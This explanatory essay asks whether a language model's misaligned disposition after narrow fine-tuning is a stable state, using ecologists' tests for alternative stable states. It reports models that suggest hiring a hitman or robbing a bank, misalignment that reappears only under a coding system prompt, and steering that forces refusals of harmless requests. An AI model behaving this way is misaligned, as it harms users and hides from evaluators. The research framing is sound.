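# Testing whether a model's behavioral disposition is a stable basin or a shallow tendency

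## What it would mean for a disposition to be a stable state

Developers first train a language model, which is a large neural network, to predict text. They then train it further on examples and ratings until it answers questions helpfully, declines some requests and avoids dangerous advice. This later training gives the model dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways across many prompts, measured as rates or scores. For example, a model might refuse 98% of requests for malicious code, or agree with a user's mistake a third of the time. More training can change a disposition, and a prompt can override it for the length of a conversation. It is harder to say whether the disposition would return after being changed or overridden.

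Ecologists have studied the same kind of question since the late 1960s. When a clear lake turns murky, its managers need to know whether it has entered a second stable state or is only responding to changed conditions, because the two require different repairs. Language model researchers have recently borrowed terms such as "basin" and "attractor" from the theory ecologists use, but they do not all use them in the same way.

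### A model trained on bad financial advice

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, on 6,000 questions about money with risky answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar dataset, in which the answers advise people to put their emergency fund into volatile assets, borrow for speculation, or concentrate their savings in high-risk investments. Rao and colleagues then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after the training on risky advice began.

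Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that they first found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning the model on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The original model gave misaligned answers to none of their selected questions, and the fine-tuned one to about 20%. The fine-tuned model might suggest that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, or that a user tired of their husband hire a hitman. Other groups have since reached rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment with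 wrong advice in each of eight fields, including personal finance. Their model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones, so the models had not simply lost their safety training.

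Has the model moved to a new stable state, or has training changed it only temporarily? Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on safe answers to the same financial questions, and misalignment collapsed within 40 examples. When they brought the risky answers back, the model stayed aligned, as if it had returned to a stable aligned state. But this apparent stability came largely from a difference in answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the risky answers misaligned the model again. They could not have seen this from the misalignment curve alone.

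### State, driver and basin

Ecologists call the quantity whose stability is in question the state variable. In the lake, this is the amount of algae. A driver is an outside condition that affects the state variable but is not affected by it, such as nutrient runoff from farmland. A stable state is one to which the system returns after a small push while the driver stays fixed. Alternative stable states are two or more stable states that are possible at the same value of the driver. A shallow lake may have them because algae shade out the bottom plants, and without those plants, sediment gets stirred up and feeds more algae. The water can therefore stay murky at a nutrient level that would also allow clear water.

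The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of all starting points from which the system moves to that state. People often picture the system as a ball in a valley. The valley's width determines how large a push the ball can take without rolling into the next valley. Its steepness determines how fast the ball rolls back, which is the recovery rate. A narrow valley can have steep walls and a wide one can be nearly flat, so a quick return after a small push is weak evidence that the ball would return after a large one.

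A ball on a level table stays where someone puts it, but it has no basin because nothing brings it back after a push. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of a stable state, and this matters more for language models than for lakes.

In the financial case, the natural state variable is the share of misaligned answers, and the natural driver is the mix of training data. Wang and colleagues varied this kind of driver by changing the proportion of bad examples in a dataset fixed at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. The mix is a driver only as long as the model's behavior does not alter it. If a developer retrains the model on its own answers, the mix depends on the state, and the developer has to treat it as a second state variable.

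### How good a state variable is the misaligned share?

The share of a model's answers that are misaligned depends on several measurement choices, whereas ecologists can usually agree on how much algae a lake holds. With eight questions and 50 answers to each, a rate near 20% has a standard error of up to two percentage points from sampling alone, so a change of that size between two stages of training may be only noise. The choice of questions also matters. One of the usual eight is about making money quickly, and a model trained on risky financial advice can fail it without having generalized. For this reason, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts only answers outside the subject of the training data.

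The choice of prompts matters even more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored fine-tuned models on 822 prompts taken from real chats and measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the internal representation of the model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers were less harmful the farther the prompt lay from the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Such a model therefore has no single level of misalignment. Its measured rate depends on which prompts are averaged, and a researcher who picks prompts closer to the fine-tuning data will report a stronger disposition.

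The rate of a behavior can also return to its old value even if the model has not fully recovered. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, it was substantially misaligned on two of the eight. Measuring the rate under the coding prompt as a second state variable would detect this remaining misalignment, which the usual one misses.

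### An equation with two stable states

The smallest equation that has everything in it is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

where x is the state variable, r the driver and t time. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, use it as a standard test case, with λ in place of r. The term x is a feedback that drives the state away from zero in whichever direction it already leans. The term −x³ stops it from running off to infinity. For a disposition, one can read low x as "rarely misaligned", high x as "often misaligned", and r as the pressure from bad training data, measured from some midpoint. Nothing guarantees that fine-tuning obeys this equation. It is here to fix what the words mean.

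The system rests where dx/dt is zero, which at r = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and +1. If x starts at 0.1, dx/dt is about +0.1, so x climbs to +1. If x starts at 1.1, dx/dt is about −0.23, so x falls back to +1. Negative starting values move to −1 in the same way. The points +1 and −1 are therefore stable states, and zero is an unstable point that divides their basins.

A resting point is stable where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is negative, which is where x is more than 1/√3, or about 0.577, from zero. As the driver r falls below zero, the upper stable state moves down and the unstable point moves up until they meet at x = 0.577. Since a resting point satisfies r = x³ − x, this happens at r = −2/√27, or about −0.385. This meeting is called a fold, and below that value of r the upper state no longer exists. The lower state has a fold at x = −0.577 and r = +0.385. Both stable states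 exist when r is between the two folds, and only one exists outside that range.

Suppose r rises slowly from −1. The system follows the lower state, through x = −1 at r = 0 and x = −0.88 at r = 0.2. Just past r = 0.385, the lower state disappears and x rises to about 1.15. If r then falls back to 0.2, x settles at 1.09 rather than −0.88, and it stays in the upper state until r falls past −0.385. This is called hysteresis, which means that the system switches at one driver value on the way up and at another on the way down.

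The equation gives both the width and the steepness of the basin. At r = 0, the upper state is a distance of 1 from the boundary of its basin, so it survives any smaller downward push. At r = −0.3, the state is at 0.79 and the boundary is at 0.34, so a downward push of 0.45 is enough to move it out of the basin. The recovery rate also falls, from 2 to about 0.86 per unit of time. Width and steepness both decline here because the system is approaching the fold, but one can change without the other. For example, multiplying the whole right-hand side of the equation by ten makes recovery ten times as fast but leaves every resting point and boundary where it was.

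Compare an equation with only one stable state:

dx/dt = tanh(10r) − x

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and the factor of 10 makes it steep. For every r the system has exactly one resting point, x = tanh(10r), and returns to it from any starting value of x.

| Driver r | Stable states of r + x − x³ | Stable state of tanh(10r) − x |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.00 |
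| −0.2 | −1.09 or 0.88 | −0.96 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 or 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

An experimenter who measured only the top and bottom rows would find a low value and then a high one in both systems. A single upward sweep of r would show an abrupt rise in both. The systems differ in the middle rows, where the first can be in either of two states depending on its past, while the second retraces its path when r comes down again, provided r moves slowly enough for x to keep up. Ecologists have settled on a handful of manipulations that probe those middle rows, and these do not include plotting a sharp rise, such as that of a disposition during training.

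### Ways to push a model

Four interventions do most of the pushing in experiments on language models.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. After each small batch of examples, the training program shifts the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, to make the example answers more probable.

A low-rank adapter fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights while the original weights stay frozen. For a given weight matrix W, training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. In the smallest version, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter has rank 1. Rao and colleagues used both this version and a rank-32 version applied to more parts of the network. Removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly, but this should not count as recovery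 because the experimenter has removed the push and all its effects.

Prompting changes only the text the model reads, not its weights. That text may be a user's message or a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. At each layer, the model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. The experimenter picks a layer and adds a chosen vector v to its activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) looked for an honesty vector by having a model answer 50 scenarios under an honest instruction and again under a deceptive one. They then fitted a classifier to the two sets of activations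 and used the direction that best separated them.

Each of these can be a pulse, which ends, or a press, which is kept up. Pulses include a vector added at one token and forty risky examples followed by ordinary data. Presses include a vector added at every token, a system prompt that stays in place for the whole conversation, and a permanent share of risky examples in the data mix. A press shows how the system responds to a new condition, but you can only learn whether the system returns to its earlier state after the push stops.

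### A model's weights do not move by themselves

After a disturbance to a lake ends, algae still grow and die, fish eat and sediment settles. These processes return the lake to its old state or move it to a new one. A model's weights, by contrast, stay fixed once training stops, so a developer can store a misaligned model for a year, load it again and find the same rate of misaligned answers. This doesn't show that the misalignment is a stable state, since a ball on a flat table also stays where it is left.

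Any claim that a disposition "recovers" therefore needs a process that changes some state. There are three candidates: further training changes the weights, each layer of the network changes a token's activations, and each added token changes the context, meaning all the text the model has as input.

| | Continued training | Passage through the layers | Growth of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variable | The weights, or a rate measured from them | The activations at one token position, or their extent along one direction | The text in the context, or a score for its latest part |
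| Driver | The mix of training data and the training settings | The weights and the earlier text | The weights, the standing instructions, and the rule for what stays in the context |
| Noise | The order of the examples and other random choices in training | None in an ordinary run | The random choice of each token |
| Clock | Training step | Layer | Token, turn or loop step |

#### Continued training

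This is the closest match to the lake, because the developer can hold the driver constant and let the system run, though few experiments do so. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. The misalignment was almost gone after 35 steps, which shows that the model can reach an aligned state under good data. But the experimenters had changed the driver from all bad data to all good data, and under both equations above, the state would follow such a change. They did not test whether an aligned copy and a misaligned copy of the model would settle into different states under some intermediate mix.

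Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the disposition raises a different problem. If a misaligned model stays misaligned after fine-tuning on French grammar, a basin may have held it there, or the training may not have pushed the disposition either way, just as a ball stays put on a level table when nothing pushes it.

Because of noise, training runs on the same data produce different curves, so Betley and colleagues trained each version of one model with five random seeds and plotted the range. Developers also commonly reduce the size of the training steps toward the end of a run. The weights then stop changing whether or not they have reached a stable state, so a flat end to a training curve may reflect only the schedule.

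#### The passage through the layers

Each layer of the network takes in activations, computes a correction and adds it to them, so h_{l+1} = h_l + f(h_l). *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares this update to one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, so the sequence of layers can be read as time and the activations as a moving point.

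On that reading, activations can recover from a push within a single forward pass. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes activations that return close to their original course after a disturbance, "akin to a pseudo-attractor". In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the trace of an injected vector shrank roughly exponentially over the later layers. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) sent circles of artificial activations through blocks of layers to see where the layers squeezed neighboring points together and where they spread them apart. Activations from real text sat in regions where points were squeezed together, separated by regions where points were spread apart. The paper describes steering as moving an activation from one squeezed region to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, moving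 the activation at a single token position into the region for refusal was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

These are returns, or at least look like them, so they are closer to the ecologists' meaning than most uses of "basin". Still, the analogy is strained in two places. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, whereas a lake follows the same rules from one day to the next. The process also ends after a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, after which the model emits a token and the pass is over, so the question of where the system would settle if one waited has no literal answer.

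Finlayson and colleagues set out to explain why a model keeps producing coherent text after a disturbance to its activations. A misaligned answer can also be coherent, so layers that clean up disturbances might restore a bad disposition as readily as a good one.

#### The growth of the text

A model produces one token, adds it to the context, and uses the extended context to produce the next. Its earlier output therefore shapes its later output, which is the same kind of feedback that keeps a murky lake murky. The model acts as a fixed rule for extending the text, and only the text changes.

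Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a model its own output for 30 steps, injected foreign text partway through and checked where the run ended. In the main setup, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time even with no injection. An injection that appeared to change the ending in half of all runs would therefore have raised that rate by only about 15 percentage points.

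The rule for what stays in the context mattered just as much. In one version of the loop, each output replaced the previous text, so an injected passage became the new state and the run "switched" by definition, whatever the model would have done with the passage. In a loop that keeps everything, the injected passage stays in the context until the end, so an intended pulse (a temporary perturbation) becomes a press (a sustained one). The perturbation can end while the run continues only if old text drops out of the context. By then the model has written replies to the injected passage, and some of them may still be in the context.

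In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates began in a shared region, as measured by a numerical summary of each reply, and drifted apart until each model occupied its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins" and rightly present the phrase as an analogy. Different models have different weights, and the weights are a driver in this process, so a system with a single stable state per driver value would also produce one end region for each model. Alternative stable states would require two end regions for the same model under the same instructions.

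Some work mixes the last two processes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) defines two basins in activation space, one for correct answers and one for invented ones, but each time step generates a whole token, which then feeds back into the input. This choice is legitimate, but a basin across token steps differs from a basin across layers, even though both consist of activations.

### A basin in one process need not be a basin in another

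The weights appear twice in the table, as the state variable of training and as a driver of the other two processes. Training changes the weights slowly, and this changes how the two faster processes behave. A conversation can therefore settle into a harmful pattern that persists through every attempt to talk the model out of it, but disappears in a new conversation because the weights have not changed. The layers may also absorb a large steering vector, yet a few dozen training examples may still be enough to change the disposition in every future conversation, because training alters the layers that absorbed the vector.

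So recovery from steering is no evidence that a disposition will withstand fine-tuning, and a disposition that fine-tuning easily removes may still be hard to dislodge with a prompt. These processes may be linked, but researchers would need to measure any links.

Two further uses of "basin" involve no process, so neither by itself describes a return. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a region of weight space in which random changes to the weights leave a model's performance nearly the same, and beyond which performance collapses. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) charts prompts on a grid by how indirect they are and how much authority they invoke, and calls any connected patch where the harm score exceeds 0.5 an "attraction basin". Such a patch shows where a model fails, but no prompt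 in it moves toward any other. The region of weights could become part of a basin in the ecologists' sense if training supplied the motion. But training moves the weights by following the slope of the loss, the measure of error on the training data, and a flat region has hardly any slope. A model pushed a short way across a flat region would keep its performance and stay where the push had left it.

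## What ecologists accept as proof of two stable states

Ecologists wrote about alternative stable states long before anyone demonstrated them in a real lake or reef. Richard Lewontin introduced the idea in *The Meaning of Stability* (1969). Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, tied it to resilience, which ecologists measure as the distance from a stable state to the edge of its basin. In 1977 Robert May described the same folded curve of resting points that the equation r + x − x³ = 0 gives.

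The early field evidence was weaker than the theory. John Sutherland hung empty plates in the sea at Beaufort, North Carolina, and observed them for eight years. Sponges, barnacles, tunicates and other animals settled on them, and quite different communities developed on plates in the same water. In 1974 he described such communities as multiple stable points. But a community can persist on a plate simply because newcomers have no room to settle until the adults die. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed the field's experiments and concluded that Sutherland's communities had not lasted long enough to count as stable states.

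### The same environment and a full turnover

In *On the Evidence Needed to Judge Ecological Stability or Persistence* (1983), Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa proposed that each state must maintain itself for at least one complete turnover to count as stable. A turnover is complete when every individual present at the start has died and been replaced. They also proposed that both states must occur in the same environment, since a wet field and a dry field grow different plants whatever their history.

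The turnover rule keeps ecologists from mistaking adults that have outlived the conditions that produced them for a second stable state. Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore, and mussels spread over it. The mussels were still there fifteen years after he stopped, but that was too short a time to show a second stable state, because these mussels can live for more than 20 years. The bed was aging and shrinking at its edges. The returning starfish kept young mussels from growing large, so nothing replaced the old ones as they died.

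Schröder and colleagues quantified the rule by dividing the time an experimenter watched the system after the manipulation ended by the life span of its longest-lived species. They required a ratio of at least one. A yeast culture watched for 80 hours had a ratio of 12. An experiment on mangrove ants had a ratio of less than a tenth, because it lasted 27 weeks and queens of one of the species live for about seven years. A population that cycles or even fluctuates chaotically can meet this requirement, provided it keeps doing so.

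The requirement that both states occur in the same environment was more disputed. On the shores of Hudson Bay, geese strip patches of salt marsh bare. The exposed soil becomes saltier, which keeps plants from returning. On a strict reading of Connell and Sousa, this difference in soil puts bare and green patches in different environments, so they cannot be alternative states. Charles Peterson objected to this in 1984, asking whether such a criterion rules out multiple stable points altogether. He argued that a factor the organisms themselves change belongs to the system and not to its environment. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, agree, and call it a common misconception that all physical conditions are external.

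Peterson was right about this. If salty soil helps keep a patch bare, a definition that excludes it also excludes the feedback that can create two states. But the reply also lets a careless researcher relabel any awkward difference between two sites as part of the system. Schröder and colleagues therefore ask for a separate experiment showing that the organisms cause the physical difference. The salt marsh had such an experiment, and other researchers had also fenced geese out of 25-square-meter plots for 13 years without the plants returning, so the review counts the marsh as a demonstrated case.

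### Why a sudden jump is not enough

Peterson shared his opponents' high standard of evidence. He wrote that "only by experiments could one convincingly demonstrate multiple stable states" (quoted by Schröder and colleagues). Observers had been relying on patterns that two stable states would produce, but other causes produce them too.

Abrupt change over time is the most popular of these patterns. The North Pacific ecosystem seemed to shift suddenly in 1977 and again in 1989, and ecologists often cited these shifts as moves between stable states. Longer records suggested a regular cycle lasting decades, in which anchovies and sardines alternate. An abrupt change can also occur in a system that has only one stable state at each level of the driver, either because the driver itself changes suddenly or because it moves smoothly through a range where the system responds steeply.

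Surveys of many sites have the same weakness. Floating-plant cover across 158 Dutch ditches had a distribution with two humps, with many ditches at either end of the range and few in between. Either two stable states or a steep response with only one stable state could produce this pattern. The earlier equation, dx/dt = tanh(10r) − x, has one stable state for each value of r. If r is spread evenly between −1 and 1 across sites, about 85% of them will settle above 0.9 or below −0.9, and a histogram of x will show two tall humps.

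Plotting the state against the driver provides only limited evidence of two stable states. In shallow lakes, the relation between phosphorus and underwater shade follows one line where cyanobacteria dominate and another where other algae do. These lines may be the two branches of a folded curve, or the lakes may differ in something nobody measured. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field patterns can never establish whether a system has two stable states. Failing to find a pattern doesn't rule them out either, because statistical tests for a two-peaked distribution often miss one in datasets of the size ecologists usually have.

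Some researchers instead demonstrated a positive feedback experimentally, for example by showing that plants improve the soil they grow in. This is a real manipulation, but it tests only one part of the system, and other processes may outweigh the feedback. A simple model shows how strong the feedback has to be:

dY/dt = a − Y + Yᵖ/(Yᵖ + 1)

Here Y is some property of the ecosystem such as plant cover, a is the driver, −Y is loss, and the last term is the ecosystem's replacement of itself. The exponent p sets how sharply self-replacement increases as Y grows. Two stable states can exist only if self-replacement rises faster than loss at some value of Y, which requires a slope greater than 1. At p = 2 the steepest slope is 0.65, so the system has only one stable state for every value of a, even though more plants lead to more plants. At p = 4 the steepest slope is about 1.07, which is just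 enough to make a second stable state possible. The feedback is present in both cases, so an experiment that shows only that it exists cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Four experiments that can show two states

Schröder and colleagues accept four experimental designs as direct tests.

**The state jumps at different thresholds on the way up and down.** The experimenter raises the driver in small steps, waiting for the system to settle at each one, until the state jumps, then lowers the driver in the same way. If there are two stable states, the jump back comes at a lower value than the jump up. The driver has to pass the threshold, because the system hardly moves at the threshold itself. The experimenter also has to use the same system throughout. Ten tanks, each kept at a different nutrient level, give a response curve but cannot show whether a tank's state depends on its past levels.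 The experimenter does not have to return the system to its original state. If the driver goes back below the level of the first jump and the state does not jump back, the two thresholds differ.

The review found only one conclusive experiment of this kind. It used baker's yeast in a vessel with a continuous inflow of fresh medium, and the driver was the inflow rate. The yeast could either hold steady or oscillate. After it switched from one state to the other, it did not switch back when the inflow rate returned to the value at which it had switched.

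Ecologists accept **non-recovery after a push** as proof of two stable states. The experimenter keeps the driver fixed, pushes the state once, stops, and waits until the organisms have been replaced at least once. A system with two stable states recovers from small pushes but not large ones, whereas a system with one recovers from any push. In an old field, Oswald Schmitz kept predatory spiders out of small plots. The diverse plant community recovered after one year of exclusion. After two years or more, a species of goldenrod dominated the plots and continued to dominate once the spiders could return. Comparing the short and long exclusions is more informative than non-recovery alone because it places the edge of the basin between one and two years of exclusion.

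The species that the push removed must be able to return. If an experimenter kills all the snails in a sealed tank, the tank will stay free of snails whether or not that state is a basin.

**Divergence from different starting points.** Experimenters start several copies of a system in different states under identical conditions. The copies converge if the system has only one stable state, but can settle into different states if it has two. Marten Scheffer and colleagues grew floating duckweed and submerged waterweed together in eight-liter containers, varying how much of each they planted. After 57 days, either the duckweed or the waterweed dominated, depending on the starting mix. Other experiments vary the order in which species arrive. Their results are easy to misread, because two communities may differ only because some species never had a chance to enter one of them. Philip Warren and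 colleagues checked for this in a study of seven microbial species by introducing the missing species into each apparently stable community, and found no alternative stable states.

**Random divergence of identical copies.** In this design the copies also start out alike, and chance alone separates them. Each resulting state must last for a full turnover. Edward McCauley and colleagues kept water fleas and algae in identical tanks for about 90 days. Some tanks developed large predator-prey cycles, while others had smaller cycles that followed the generations of water fleas. Schröder and colleagues admit that this design is not strictly a manipulation and reveals little about the mechanism. Too much randomness can also make the two groups indistinguishable.

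Pushing an ecosystem or starting it from different conditions can reveal two states only at driver values where both exist. Jonathan Chase started artificial ponds with different ratios of snails to predatory insects, and the ponds diverged only when their productivity was intermediate. If Chase had tested only ponds with low or high productivity, he would have found a single state.

### What the 2005 review found

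Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments that followed one of these designs. They set aside 14 as inconclusive, mostly because the experiments had been too short. Thirteen of the other 21 demonstrated alternative stable states, and eight showed that the system lacked them.

| | Two states shown | Two states absent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By test** | | | |
| Different thresholds up and down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
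| Non-recovery after a push | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence from different starts | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **By setting** | | | |
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |

62% of the conclusive experiments found two stable states. That figure doesn't measure how common such systems are, because researchers tend to run these experiments where they already suspect two states. The eight negative results are arguably the more useful finding, because they show that systems researchers thought worth testing can still fail the criteria.

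Ten of 12 conclusive laboratory experiments were positive, compared with three of nine in the field. If both settings had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 3% of the time. Schröder and colleagues consider two explanations more plausible than field studies running out of time, since they had already removed the studies that were too short and similar numbers remained in each setting. One is that laboratory researchers mostly use small organisms that reproduce quickly, and these may differ from mussels and fish. The other is that the constant conditions of a laboratory may allow two states to form that weather and other disturbances would wipe out in nature. The review's data are not enough to separate these explanations, because nearly all the long-lived animals were in the field studies.

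The reviewers accepted six of the 13 positive cases despite minor flaws, because other evidence supported them. The yeast experiment on thresholds was one of the six, because its inflow never passed the upper threshold. The salt marsh and Schmitz's old field were among the seven without such flaws.

### Seaweed on the reefs of Moorea

None of the review's three conclusive marine experiments found two stable states. Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) later made a much stronger case for them in *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs*, a study of Moorea, an island in French Polynesia. Starfish and other disturbances killed nearly all the coral on the island's outer slope between 2007 and 2010, but the coral there grew back quickly. In the lagoon, some damaged patches of reef became overgrown with a tough brown seaweed, *Turbinaria ornata*, and stayed overgrown,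 sometimes right beside patches that the seaweed had not taken over.

The driver was grazing by fish. The researchers placed tiles in wire cages with holes of four sizes, so that larger holes admitted larger fish, and left a fifth set of cages open at the top to allow normal grazing. In some cages, all the tiles began with a thin turf of small algae. In others, half of the tiles carried adult *Turbinaria*. The lagoon cages stayed in place for two years, long enough for the seaweed population to turn over at least five times.

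At the middle level of grazing in the lagoon, cages that began with turf ended with almost no seaweed, while cages that began with *Turbinaria* still had 30% as much seaweed as the most protected cages. It therefore took more grazing to remove seaweed than to keep it out. On the outer slope, the starting state mattered only at the second-lowest level of grazing, which is far below the level the fish there provide. Schmitt and colleagues call this a test for hysteresis, though in the terms of the 2005 review it is a divergence test repeated at five levels of grazing.

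They then experimented on 60 whole patches of reef, all initially covered in *Turbinaria*. Divers left 15 alone. On another 15 they removed the adult plants but left the young ones, as a heavy swell would, and on the remaining 30 they removed everything, as a cyclone might. After 26 months, the seaweed had regained its former dominance on 13 of the 15 moderately disturbed patches, but on only one of the 30 stripped patches. The patches were still in those states at 37 months.

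To test whether the divers had damaged the stripped surfaces or no seaweed spores were reaching them, the researchers put a small cage over part of the surface on half of the stripped patches. Within a year seaweed was growing and maturing inside the cages, so the surface was suitable and spores were arriving. Outside, fish were eating the young plants. Adult *Turbinaria* is too tough and distasteful for most fish, and it shelters the young plants that settle beneath it until they toughen too. This feedback keeps a covered patch covered, and removing the adults together with the young breaks it.

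The two parts of the study complement each other. A push tests the system only at the current value of the driver, so a push on the outer slope would presumably have found a single stable state. The cages showed that a second state becomes possible there if grazing falls far enough. The review's negative results from pushes have the same limitation, since each applies to the conditions at the time of the test and provides little evidence about others.

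### Cyanobacteria under bright light

Faassen, Veraart and colleagues looked for hysteresis in cyanobacteria, the photosynthetic bacteria that form green scums on lakes (*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, 2015). These cells need light, but too much damages the machinery that captures it. A dense population shades itself and can live under light that would kill a sparse one. If the light grows too strong for shading to protect the population, some cells die, the water clears, and the survivors receive even more light. This loop can produce two stable states, one dense and one collapsed.

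Faassen and colleagues exposed a population of cells to increasingly stressful light and then improved its conditions. Recovery was delayed, and they concluded they had found hysteresis between alternative stable states. But the cells also adapted to the bright light during the experiment, and the population deviated from the course theory had predicted and escaped extinction.

Adaptation complicates any test that compares the way up with the way down. The comparison is valid only if the same rule governs both and only the state of the system differs. If the cells tolerate light better on the way down than they did on the way up, the curve itself has moved, and that may explain part of the gap between the two paths.

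Faassen and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to tell which stable state a slowly changing population is in. In a model from van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, a simulated culture starts in dim light, at 100 units, and the light then rises to 800. If the light rises by less than about 50 units a day, the culture thickens fast enough to shade itself and survives; at faster rates it collapses. Once the light returns to 100 units, the culture always recovers eventually, because it has only one stable state in dim light. But recovery is very slow compared with the culture's normal pace, so an experimenter who stopped early would wrongly report a second stable state at that light level.

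### More hysteresis without more states

*Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* (Garnier, Hulot and Petchey, 2020) raises a more general doubt about hysteresis as proof. The researchers filled 30 jars with two species of bacteria, two single-celled species that eat bacteria, and a predator that eats those two. The organisms use up oxygen, and the oxygen level affects how they live. Air replaces the oxygen in an open jar as fast as they use it, so their breathing changes the oxygen level more in a closed jar, which makes the feedback stronger. The researchers set up six jars at each of five levels between open and closed.

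They warmed every jar from 15 to 25°C over 30 days, held it there for a week, and cooled it to 15°C over another 30 days. They measured hysteresis as the average gap between a jar's values during warming and during cooling at the same temperatures. For total biomass, the gap was larger in jars with stronger feedback (p = 0.048). Oxygen showed a similar trend, but the jars varied too much for it to be statistically significant.

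This is what one would expect if stronger feedback had created a second stable state. But biomass and oxygen changed continuously, with no jar jumping from one state to another, and Garnier and colleagues found no evidence that stronger feedback had increased the number of states. The jars did fall into two groups, with lower oxygen in nine of them, including five of the six closed jars. In many of the higher-oxygen jars, the predator and its prey seem to have died out, and no new individuals could arrive from outside, so the split may not have been random divergence. Garnier and colleagues did not test whether either group was stable.

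Hysteresis can appear in a system with only one stable state if the driver changes quickly. They reproduced this effect in the model with the exponent p, which has one stable state for every value of the driver a when p is below about 4. They raised a from 0 to 1 and lowered it again. In this range of p, they measured no hysteresis when the round trip took 20,000 time steps. When the round trip took 200, they measured hysteresis that grew with the strength of the feedback. They call this "apparent" hysteresis.

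The cause is delay, which an even simpler equation can show. Let dx/dt = r − x, so that the only resting point is x = r. If r rises at a steady speed v, x eventually trails it by v, so x = r − v. If r falls at the same speed, x = r + v. The two passes therefore differ by 2v at any given r. Halving the speed halves the gap, which approaches zero as the sweep slows. With two stable states, a gap remains however slowly the driver moves.

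Scheffer and Carpenter warned in 2003 that a pattern resembling hysteresis will always appear unless the system responds much faster than the driver changes. The warning applies to some of the best-known field cases. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, underwater meadows of stonewort disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per liter, and returned only after it fell below 0.10. This may well be real hysteresis, but nobody can rerun the lake's history with phosphorus changing ten times more slowly to check.

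Hysteresis is therefore proof only when the experimenter has ruled out delay. The experimenter can repeat the sweep more slowly and see whether the gap shrinks toward zero, or hold the driver still at each step until the state stops changing. The Moorea researchers avoided the problem by keeping grazing fixed in each cage and testing each level from two starting points. Researchers who raise and then lower the share of bad examples in a language model's training data also need to rule out delay, and they have the same options.

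### Are the criteria too strict for long-lived systems?

A complete turnover takes days in a flask of microbes and may take centuries in a forest, so critics can fairly say that the rule makes alternative stable states provable only where they matter least. Scheffer and Carpenter question who should bear the burden of proof. They argue that, given current theory, it would be remarkable if ecosystems did not have alternative attractors (the term they prefer, since real ecosystems always fluctuate). Managers who assume that a system has only one could believe that pollution is easy to reverse or that a fish stock cannot collapse. Scheffer and Carpenter suggest that researchers instead try to prove that a system has a single attractor, though they concede that this would require showing that it reaches the same regime from every possible starting state.

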